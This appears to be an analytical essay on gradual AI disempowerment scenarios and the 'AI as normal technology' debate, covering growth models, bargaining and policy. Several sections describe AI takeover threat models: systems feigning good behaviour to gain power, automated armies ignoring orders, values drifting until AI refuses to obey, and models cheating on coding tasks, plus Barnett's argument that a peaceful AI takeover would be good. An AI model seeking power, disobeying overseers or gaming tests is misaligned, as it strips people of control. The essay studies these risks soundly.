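Christiano, who expects AI progress to be gradual but radical, described two ways of losing control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI gets very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure. AI can learn by trial and error to persuade a voter more easily than it can learn to help her work out which candidate would serve her interests. Police might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might own ever more valuable shares while AI advisers misled them about how their money was being used.

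For a while, people could correct such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI trained in the same way. Christiano expects people to be getting richer during much of this period, so thoughtful observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. He calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

His second route ends with a "bang". Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to get it. They would be useful and seem harmless until a war or a major cyberattack made it possible to keep power without human approval. Even then, people could lose control without visible violence, for example if a general gave an order and the automated army ignored it.

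Christiano's scenarios arise because developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people want, so better technical methods could prevent these scenarios. But Kulveit and colleagues think competition could disempower people even if those methods worked.

A slow transition gives people more time to notice either problem, but they may not be able to reverse it. Christiano told AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done. The AI workers could also stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Broad automation involves this kind of delegation, so people would have to reverse it early, when the dangers were still hard to see.

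### What would secure property and votes?

After the twenty years of growth in the example above, people might still have all their legal rights. But property is secure only if courts and police enforce the owner's rights, and elections matter only if officials carry out the result. By then, AI systems might be doing most of the work of courts, police and government offices.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed this problem with Wiblin in August 2025. He drew a comparison with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land and political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. Kings, likewise, once held nearly absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

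Duvenaud expects the first years to look very good for the average person, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger would come later, after the economy had doubled many times and land or energy had become scarce. A government might then object to a few families using an acre of land that could support millions of digital minds. He admits he has no conclusive argument that this would happen, and thinks people might keep a small income from their property indefinitely.

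Duvenaud is also pessimistic about elections. Voters might choose politicians who promised to protect human jobs, but competition with other countries would stop them from keeping that promise. Large numbers of unemployed people would have time to protest, and governments might restrict their freedom because the protests were so effective. Wiblin pointed out that people who can frighten a government still have some power. Duvenaud's scenario therefore depends on governments being able to suppress protests without relying on people to do it.

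Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. That estimate includes other routes besides a gradual loss of influence. He thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence, and then AI systems turn out to have the wrong goals or take over quickly.

Barnett has more faith in the law. He points out that each of us is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, yet few people live in fear of it, because the law protects them. He thinks people could live on property and investments after AI took over their work, much as retired people do now.

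Retired people are a more favourable case than he acknowledges. They can vote, and the officials who pay their pensions are often their children's age and expect to be old themselves. AI systems would have no such personal interest in protecting people. They might still do so if developers gave them that goal, or if they benefited from the same laws that protect people. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise the second possibility.

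### Why AI systems might leave people's wealth alone

Erdil told Patel that if AI systems did most of the economy's work and somehow coordinated to take over, they could probably succeed. But he doesn't think this shows that they would. He said the United States could easily conquer Guatemala but has little reason to.

One of his reasons is that AI systems would develop inside the existing economy. Besiroglu added that using today's markets and supply chains is far more efficient for them than building a separate economy on an island. They would start as a small part of the workforce and expand under rules that help everyone coordinate, and breaking those rules would have drawbacks.

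Erdil's other reason is that AI systems would gain little from robbing people. In the example, seizing everything people received would raise the AI systems' income by about 11% after ten years but by only 1% after twenty, because people's share of income shrinks. But people's ability to resist would probably shrink too, and even a small gain can be worth taking if there is almost no downside.

AI systems could also take people's property without abandoning property law altogether. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free people while denying slaves any property. AI systems could similarly keep reliable rules for trading with one another while excluding people from those rules.

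Patel's counterexample was the East India Company. It arrived in India as a trader, depended heavily on Indian labour and could have kept trading with the Mughal Empire, but it took over instead. Erdil accepted that the Company had begun by trading, but he chose not to discuss why it stopped.

He answered that AI systems may not be a natural group. Young people could seize the wealth of the old if they all worked together, but they don't think of themselves as a side in a conflict. Patel replied that conquerors don't have to be united. During his conquest of Mexico, Hernán Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and the people he was conquering still lost. Many AI systems are also copies of one another, which could make cooperation easier.

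The East India Company had more to gain than AI systems would in Erdil's scenario. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which was very valuable to a trading company. If this difference explains the Company's behaviour, the middle of the transition could be more dangerous than the end, because AI systems would already be powerful and people would still have a lot worth taking.

Erdil said his strongest reason for doubting a takeover was the character of AI. He asked Patel whether he could imagine the AI systems of 2025 taking over. Patel mentioned research by OpenAI in which models planned in their written reasoning to cheat on coding tasks. Erdil compared them to students who take a test with the answers printed on the back. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since schools keep answer keys from students to prevent cheating. The models of 2025 also had far less opportunity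 to take power than systems that ran most of the economy would have.

### What bargaining can protect

Besiroglu argued that AI systems with different goals from ours would still have good reason to negotiate. Fighting is wasteful, so both sides can usually do better by settling. Different goals alone don't cause wars, which also tend to require something else, such as a mistake about the other side's strength or a belief that a piece of land is too sacred to trade.

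A simple calculation shows how much this would protect people. Let people and AI systems dispute wealth worth 100 units, all of which would go to the winner of a fight. AI systems win with probability p, and fighting costs them c units. On average they would get 100p − c by fighting, so the most that people could keep in a settlement is:

100 × (1 − p) + c

| AI systems' chance of winning | Cost of fighting to them | Most that people could keep |
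|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 11 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |

Bargaining can prevent a war without protecting people's share. Patel used the Opium Wars to make this point. Settling with Britain may have been better for China than fighting on, but it was worse than never having dealt with the British Empire.

A small share could still be worth a lot. If the economy had grown 190-fold, 2% of it would be almost four times everything the world produces today. Besiroglu sees much less to worry about in a peaceful handover, because people would gain access to a much larger economy and better technology. But his optimism requires the settlement to last. If AI systems kept getting stronger, they could repeatedly demand new terms, and people who saw this coming would have a reason to resist early.

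Erdil also questioned whether people should expect to stay in charge. He would be surprised if biological humans were still making all the important decisions in a million years, even if nobody ever built advanced AI. He suggested that much of what people fear about AI is simply rapid change. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize go further in their essay on the future of AI, arguing that humanity has never had much choice about which technologies to develop.

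Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies had to keep people alive and working, whether or not anyone steered history. Automation could remove that need, and the protection it gave people, even if deliberate control was always weak. They don't claim that people have deliberately steered history, so their argument is consistent with the fact that nobody planned the rise of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution.

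Erdil's account of slavery supports their argument more than his own. Patel credited British abolitionists with changing the world's values, but Erdil thought slavery ended mainly because industrialisation had made it inefficient. He pointed out that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without pressure from Britain. If economic incentives did more than moral persuasion to free people, there is less reason to expect people to still be treated well once they are no longer economically useful.

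### Three ways of losing power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales examines whether more powerful AI necessarily means less powerful people. He separates the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients will be able to do more too. Only power over others has to come at someone else's expense, and even that can be harmless, as when a good basketball coach gives orders to a willing team.

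He then distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

| Kind | What people lose |
|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control by AI |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and relationships |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation |

People with 1% of a vast economy would probably be disenfranchised, but they wouldn't be incapacitated as long as they could afford land, food and energy. Bales gives a more extreme example in which people keep most of Earth and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

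Bales argues that AI systems have a reason to control people only within a limited range of ability. They would have to be strong enough to succeed, but weak enough to need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Even then, trade might serve them better than force. More capable systems might have no use for people, but they could still take the resources that people need, especially if no amount of land or energy would satisfy their goals.

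Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI, and that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will deliberately take everything. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence through the combined effect of many systems with modest goals. Bales leaves that effect aside and concentrates on AI systems that seek power.

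### Barnett's changing assessment

Barnett has described almost the same future several times but judged it differently. In 2023 he posted his "modal tale of AI doom", the bad outcome he found most likely. In this scenario, AI would improve step by step, and its share of world output would rise from 10% to nearly 100% within one to ten years. Growth would speed up at least tenfold. People would retire and hand over real power while keeping their official titles.

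In this scenario, almost all AI systems are at first content to work for people, but their values gradually drift until they decide to stop listening. Humans are then disempowered or go extinct, even though no AI has deceived anyone. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and very bad, and wasn't sure what to do about it. He gave it less than a 50% chance, mainly because people could ask honest AI systems to predict the problem and help prevent it.

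One reader asked why AI systems that cared about people would let their successors stop caring. Barnett answered that people can't prevent their own values from changing over the generations either. The reader thought the comparison was poor because developers have much more freedom in designing AI systems than anyone has in shaping people. Developers could also use other AI systems to monitor and filter inputs that might change a system's values. Competition could still push developers to skip this monitoring, so the disagreement is partly about how much the monitoring would cost.

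In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covered two very different futures. In one, which he considered acceptable and more or less the default, people receive less than 1% of world income but live very well. In the other, which he considered much worse and less likely, AI systems keep people poor and oppressed.

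Barnett argues on moral grounds that human values deserve no special privilege. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he wrote that he would be happy to give AI systems legal rights and some control of the future even if they didn't share his values, just as he would with human children. He also sees a favorable precedent in the decline of the aristocracy. Aristocrats lost power as a class, but many did well individually, and most people today are glad that others gained power. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, he thinks their rise could be good in the same way.

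After Barnett and his co-founders called full automation inevitable and desirable in October 2025, a critic brought up the tale of doom. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than the critic supposed, and that the tale was still his best guess about how things could go wrong. He said he had worded it badly in 2023 because he hadn't distinguished violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment. He thought a violent takeover would be bad, but "a peaceful AI takeover would be good". He also argued that faster AI development could save billions of lives through medical advances, which he thought justified a low risk of a violent takeover.

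Barnett's prediction has therefore changed less than his judgement. But the doom scenario doesn't fit clearly into either of his categories. It begins with people willingly handing over power to AI systems that serve them, and ends with those systems refusing to obey, which people would not have agreed to. To call such a takeover peaceful, Barnett would have to show that people could still withdraw their consent, or that they would be safe without that option.

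He agrees that it would be bad if many people became destitute, even if nobody broke the law. He expects so much abundance that welfare, investments, charity, family support and a few remaining human jobs would easily provide for everyone. In the income example, maintaining today's living standards would take only about 0.5% of output after twenty years, which supports his view that this would be affordable but doesn't show who would make sure people received the money.

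### Would people stop it in time?

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But that advance could be interrupted, because millions of people could lose their jobs early on, while they still had votes and while armies and government offices still depended on human staff. Erdil and Barnett themselves expect waves of job losses to change public opinion before growth becomes explosive.

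Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country or company that held back would fall behind its rivals. This is a serious obstacle to acting alone, but less of one to an international agreement. They also propose tracking early signs of the problem, such as changes in labour's share of income and in the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Such measurements partly meet the complaint by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that their critics' arguments are too scattered to address as a single case.

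Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, knows of no good solution and doubts that people would survive long after gradually losing control. Duvenaud also considers the problem very hard, but he favours legal mechanisms that would guarantee people part of the wealth AI creates, along with better forecasting and more reliable government. He wants these in place before it becomes obvious that human workers and voters no longer matter. As long as companies and governments still need people, people can use that dependence to demand such guarantees.

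## Does calling AI a general-purpose technology imply a normal future?

Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not imply a normal future. AI could spread as slowly as electricity did and still end up doing most of the work people now do for pay. Economic growth could by then be far faster than it ever was in the electrical age. Earlier technologies are fairly good evidence about how quickly AI will spread, but much weaker evidence about what happens once it can replace workers in general.

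### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use the title phrase to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their prediction depends partly on people following their advice, because they don't believe that a technology determines its own effects.

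They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and companies, customs and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages, in order, with language models, AI code editors, individuals who use AI to make simple apps, and extremely personalised software.

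Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't automatically speed up the others. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but it took them more than two decades because every round had to be safe on real roads. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

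Habits also change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that access to AI spreads much faster than serious use of it. But these figures are old, and the rapid adoption of coding agents in late 2025 suggests that some workers change their habits within weeks when a tool is good enough.

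Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. They cite factory work as a precedent, since it used to be mostly manual labour and is now largely programming, running and checking machines. Supervisors could audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict its access and install automatic cut-offs, without having to approve every decision.

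Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage companies to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Among the companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was known for its caution and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and eventually gave up. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition among social media companies rewarded those that neglected safety, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

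A gradual loss of human influence would probably be as hard to trace as the harms of social media, so markets might do little to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because military demand is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments will hold AI back.

### From "general-purpose" to "normal"

The definition of a general-purpose technology covers how widely people use it, how long it keeps improving and what further inventions it prompts. It doesn't cover jobs, growth rates or who is in charge, so calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't imply a normal future without further premises.

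| Premise | Narayanan and Kapoor | Broad-automation gradualists |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption takes decades | Yes, because people and organisations change slowly | Partly. Erdil expects AI to take decades to become capable enough, but expects fairly quick adoption after that |
| AI complements people more than it replaces them | Yes, because people move to new tasks and to supervising AI | Only during the transition |
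| Growth stays near past rates | Yes | No. They think it could rise about tenfold |
| Institutions keep up | They can, if governments prepare | Partly. They expect markets and property law to survive, but not human control of most of the economy |

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, rejects the premise that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. Erdil also rejects it, though he expects such AI to arrive much later than they do.

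Classifying people by how fast they expect change can therefore hide the outcome they expect. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and work places Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", who think AI will displace and complement workers gradually over several decades or longer. Erdil's forecast for remote work would put him near this group, yet he expects AI to eventually drive most of the economy.

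Slow adoption isn't enough to keep growth near past rates. Suppose that AI takes 40 years to spread, about as long as American factories took to benefit from electricity. Suppose also that AI can do unlimited work on the tasks it takes over, that other capital keeps pace, and that displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation then gives the average growth that AI would add each year:

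| Share of tasks people still do after 40 years | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 12% | 19% |

If people still do three-quarters of the tasks, AI adds 1 or 2 percentage points to annual growth, a large but familiar boost. If they do only a tenth, it adds 9 to 19 points, even though it spreads just as slowly. The premise that AI mostly complements people therefore matters more for growth than the premise of slow adoption.

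### Can a general-purpose technology lead to explosive growth?

A single consistent scenario in which a general-purpose technology leads to an abnormal future, even an unlikely one, would show that such technologies don't lead to a normal future by definition.

If AI took over tasks at a steady pace for 40 years, until people did only a tenth of them, it could meet every part of the definition of a general-purpose technology and would spread no faster than electricity did. Yet with an elasticity of 1/2, growth would pass 30% a year in about the 37th year, when people still did about 17% of the tasks.

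Economists' lists of general-purpose technologies include the domestication of plants, which led to towns, states and writing. By Davidson's figures, the growth rate of world output rose about tenfold over the following millennia.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They don't claim that normality follows from calling AI a general-purpose technology. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual "at first", but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of jumping from gradual effects to continuity with the past, and from there to normality. This is a little unfair, because they state the assumption openly. But it identifies the weak point in their argument, since effects that begin gradually could still lead to many different outcomes.

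### What steam and electricity added to growth

A more modest claim is that the history of general-purpose technologies makes a normal future likely. Growth rates set a rough upper limit on how much these technologies contributed, because no technology can account for more growth than took place.

| Case | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| American economy over the past 150 years | about 2% |
| Total factor productivity in the American private economy, 1920s | about 2% |
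| World output before and after the Industrial Revolution | from 0.3% to 3% |
| Explosive growth | over 30% |

The 150 years in the first row include the spread of electricity, cars and computers. Even if electricity had been the only source of growth in its best years, it would have added only about 2 percentage points a year by this measure. David and Wright attribute only part of the 1920s productivity boom to electricity, so its real contribution was smaller.

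The ceiling on steam's contribution to growth is looser. In Davidson's figures, the growth rate of world output rose by 2.7 percentage points over a few hundred years. That rise also reflects electricity, better farming, modern medicine and every other invention of the period, so steam probably contributed far less than 2.7 points in any one year.

AI would have to add about 27 percentage points to today's 3% growth rate for growth to become explosive. This is more than 13 times the most that electricity could have added, and ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who knew only that AI was a general-purpose technology should therefore consider explosive growth very unlikely.

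But we know more about AI than that it is a general-purpose technology. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all left people as the scarce input. A motor could drive a loom, but the mill still needed someone to tend it, and buying more motors didn't increase the number of people available. The historical record is good evidence about technologies that make workers more productive, but it includes none that could do nearly everything the workers did.

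The record also contains very few cases. The American economy's growth rate hardly changed between the spread of electricity and the spread of computers, which could mean that each new technology only made up for the fading effect of an earlier one. AI might do the same. But the steady 2% growth rate covers only the last 150 years. Growth has sped up enormously over a longer period, and a forecaster in 1700 who expected past rates to continue would have been badly wrong.

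### Workers that factories can make

One could object that the broad-automation gradualists have given up the comparison with electricity, because they treat AI systems as workers whose number grows with investment. If they are right, the closest precedents are the growth of the human population, which used to rise with output, and the Industrial Revolution as a whole. A gradualist who compares AI to electricity when discussing its timing, and to population growth when discussing its effects, may be picking whichever comparison suits the argument.

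The objection is correct about the size of the effect. Electrification never came close to producing explosive growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth depends on machines that can replace labour. The gradualists are fairly open about this. Besiroglu's favourite comparison is with the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson explicitly derives his argument from the period when more output led to a larger population.

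Gradualists who predict explosive growth can still learn something from electricity about how AI will spread. The gains from a general-purpose technology come from its use throughout the economy rather than in a single leading industry, and the technology needs other things to go with it. Electric motors needed new factory buildings and cheap power, and AI workers will need chips, power stations, robots and companies organised to use them. These needs remain even when the new input is labour. A country that suddenly gained a million workers would also have to find them equipment and work.

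People also learned how to use electricity by using it, one industry at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kind of learning to slow AI down. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, and companies may be unwilling to share sensitive data with an AI developer, so AI may have to learn the same kind of job separately in different places. Mechanize also assumed that AI needs practice at ordinary jobs when it planned to build simulated workplaces.

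The comparison with electrification is weaker for know-how than for buildings and power supplies. After an engineer in the 1910s worked out how to lay out an electric factory, other engineers still had to learn it from books, colleagues or their own mistakes. Once an AI system has learned to handle insurance claims, its developer can run thousands of copies. Privacy rules and differences between companies would limit how useful the copies were, but the copies wouldn't have to learn the work from scratch. The first company in each industry might therefore take years to automate its work, and the rest might follow quickly.

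Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said he and Kapoor acknowledge a transformation on that scale in their essay. But the Industrial Revolution raised world growth about tenfold, the same factor the gradualists have in mind for AI, while American growth stayed at about 2% when electricity arrived. Comparing AI to both therefore leaves the expected effect on growth unclear. Narayanan probably meant that work would change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, not that growth would speed up as much.

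### Would there be work left for people?

During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over most physical work and people moved to other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI. As AI takes over a task, the price of that task falls, and people concentrate on work that AI can't yet do, including kinds of work that don't exist today. In this way, AI could eventually do every task that people do now without making human labour unnecessary.

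When machines took over physical work, people could move to mental work. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* asks what they would move to if machines took over mental work too, and the answer isn't obvious.

In a 2026 interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan said he expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely. People would do the "interstitial tasks" in between, such as working out what to do next or dealing with something new. He thinks society is very unlikely to leave this work to AI because of "unknown unknowns".

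This is a much more radical forecast than the word "normal" suggests. If the interstitial tasks make up a quarter of today's work and AI does the rest almost for free, output would rise 16-fold with an elasticity of 1/2. If that took 50 years, growth from automation alone would average 5.7% a year, nearly three times the American rate of the past 150 years. Growth would stay near 2% only if people found new tasks almost as fast as AI took over old ones, and AI couldn't do the new ones cheaply.

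Past automation is consistent with this, since people did find new work, but they did so partly because each machine was good at only a few things. The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. Theahura sees no reason why AI couldn't also manage other AI systems, and suggests that a developer could record people doing a job and train AI on the recordings.

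Narayanan may be right to worry that recordings of people at work are not enough to teach judgement about rare events. But he would keep people in these jobs out of caution about AI, not because he has proved that AI could never do them. Companies and governments will stay cautious only if they can bear the disadvantages. If AI made better decisions than its human supervisors, and a competitor was willing to do without supervisors, the work could disappear even if customers and voters preferred to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that end-to-end automation makes systems harder to understand and control, and that these risks would discourage companies from going too far. This argument is most convincing where mistakes are quickly visible and expensive.

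### How much of the dispute is about a word?

Some of the dispute is clearly about the word "normal", which Narayanan and Kapoor apply even to electricity and the internet. Electricity changed where people lived, how long they stayed awake and what work they did, so calling AI "normal" in their sense rules out much less than it seems to. A reviewer who admired the label predicted in the legal journal Jotwell that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

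In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world they would have called their original essay "AI as Technology". They kept the word because they wanted an alternative to views that treat AI as a complete exception to history. They wrote that they only wanted people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

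The guide reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis to a causal claim: AI's benefits and harms come from its use rather than its development, and many steps lie between a new ability and its effect on society, so people have many opportunities to influence the result. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim and say that many readers find it "almost tautological".

The broad-automation gradualists could accept nearly all of this weak claim. They too think that AI affects the economy through widespread use, and that a laboratory breakthrough is only the beginning. The claim is compatible with growth of 2% or 30% a year, so anyone who falls back on it to defend "normal technology" is no longer predicting a normal future. The real disagreement is over the original essay's stronger predictions, in particular that people will stay in control and that human labour won't become superfluous.

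Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the guide that it is surprisingly hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027, because a mixture of the two may contradict itself. The broad-automation gradualists hold such a mixture. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect a gradual transition, but they also expect a radical result, as in AI 2027. The example of slow automation followed by explosive growth shows that these expectations are consistent. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves separate their economic argument from their safety argument and say that someone could coherently accept only one.

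### What both sides agreed on in 2025

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three members of the AI 2027 team. The five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrived. They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything a person can, at least as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply.

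They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things "would not be normal at all". Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this to happen, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, and growth to resemble the gradual improvement that came with electricity or the internet.

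The joint statement leaves open the possibility that strong AGI arrives by a slower route. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might remain useful along the way, but they consider the end of that route too distant to foresee or plan for. Erdil's forecast, in which AI can do all remote work around 2045, describes such a route. The gradualists are therefore predicting where it leads, which Narayanan and Kapoor decline to do.

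Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they decline in their original essay. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The gradualists can reply that they don't need to predict particular inventions, because their growth models only require that machines can replace workers and that owners reinvest the proceeds. This is a fair reply about growth, but it is less convincing about politics, where the details matter much more.

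A footnote by the AI 2027 team fits the gradualist view well. The team expects AI to stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives if a long time passes between AI that matches top people in most jobs and AI that matches them in nearly all jobs. In the 40-year example, growth becomes explosive while people still do about a sixth of the work. Ordinary experience therefore stops being a reliable guide before full automation.

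For a long time, it may be hard to tell from growth alone which side is right. Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% was 2055 to 2060. Until then, a gradualist with his timeline and someone who sees AI as a normal technology could both take ordinary growth as confirmation.

### What changed in 2026

The economy still looked normal in 2026. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that growth was average, that unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages had risen even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the short term, but it is only weak evidence against the gradualists, who mostly expected large effects on growth to come later.

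AI research has changed more. In the joint statement, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of a major result in theoretical computer science with no human input. The expectation might still hold for laboratory sciences, but it failed within a year for work that is mainly reasoning.

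The AI 2027 team has also changed its forecasts. In the joint statement, the three had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that everyone on the team now expects AI to surpass top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. They changed their minds mainly because METR found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

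Narayanan and Kapoor have always been less interested in this kind of self-improvement. They argued in their guide that better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the AI system, such as a shortage of real-world data or the time organisations need to change. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan made this exception much more prominent in his July 2026 keynote. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example. He added that he wasn't very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

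METR's finding is not yet the discontinuity that Narayanan described. The original essay predicted that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually, and a doubling of speed is consistent with that. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in their guide that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which now looks doubtful.

A software-only explosion would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow change, but it would not vindicate the broad-automation gradualists, who do not expect one. It would also leave open whether they are right that automation will be slow. If limits on chips or data stop the acceleration, it will still be unclear what happens at the end of a gradual transition.

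### Does the label justify ordinary policy?

People also use the label to argue that AI needs no unusual laws. Narayanan and Kapoor favour "resilience", which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can have powerful AI. But this advice doesn't automatically follow, even if AI turns out to be an ordinary general-purpose technology.

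Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explaining that their forecast for jobs depends on slow diffusion, whereas their views on misuse depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A hospital may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack it before then. Slow diffusion can even increase the risk if the attacker adopts AI before the hospital's security staff do.

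They judge how extraordinary a policy is by whether it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs.

"AI as Normal Technology" objects to nonproliferation mainly on practical grounds. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known. The paper estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of AI only briefly and would have to keep getting stricter. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion about a lasting ban on advanced AI. Someone can therefore doubt that strict controls would work without believing that the future will be normal.

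The gradualists' forecast would still change what governments must prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger social safety nets and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. These measures suit an economy where some occupations shrink but most people still live on wages. If wages became a tiny part of national income, governments would need another way to give most people an income, and probably legal guarantees of that income that were hard to remove.

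A legislature could pass such guarantees through its normal process, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria they might not be very extraordinary, even though they would transform taxation and property. A gradual transition would at least leave time for that process.

Governments also have to consider what happens if they choose the wrong forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many measures that would help in any future, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Other measures involve a trade-off. They favour releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, because this prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

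They advise governments to be cautious with open models and ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. The case for treating AI as normal is therefore much stronger for decisions a government can reverse, such as how to regulate AI in hospitals, than for those it can't.
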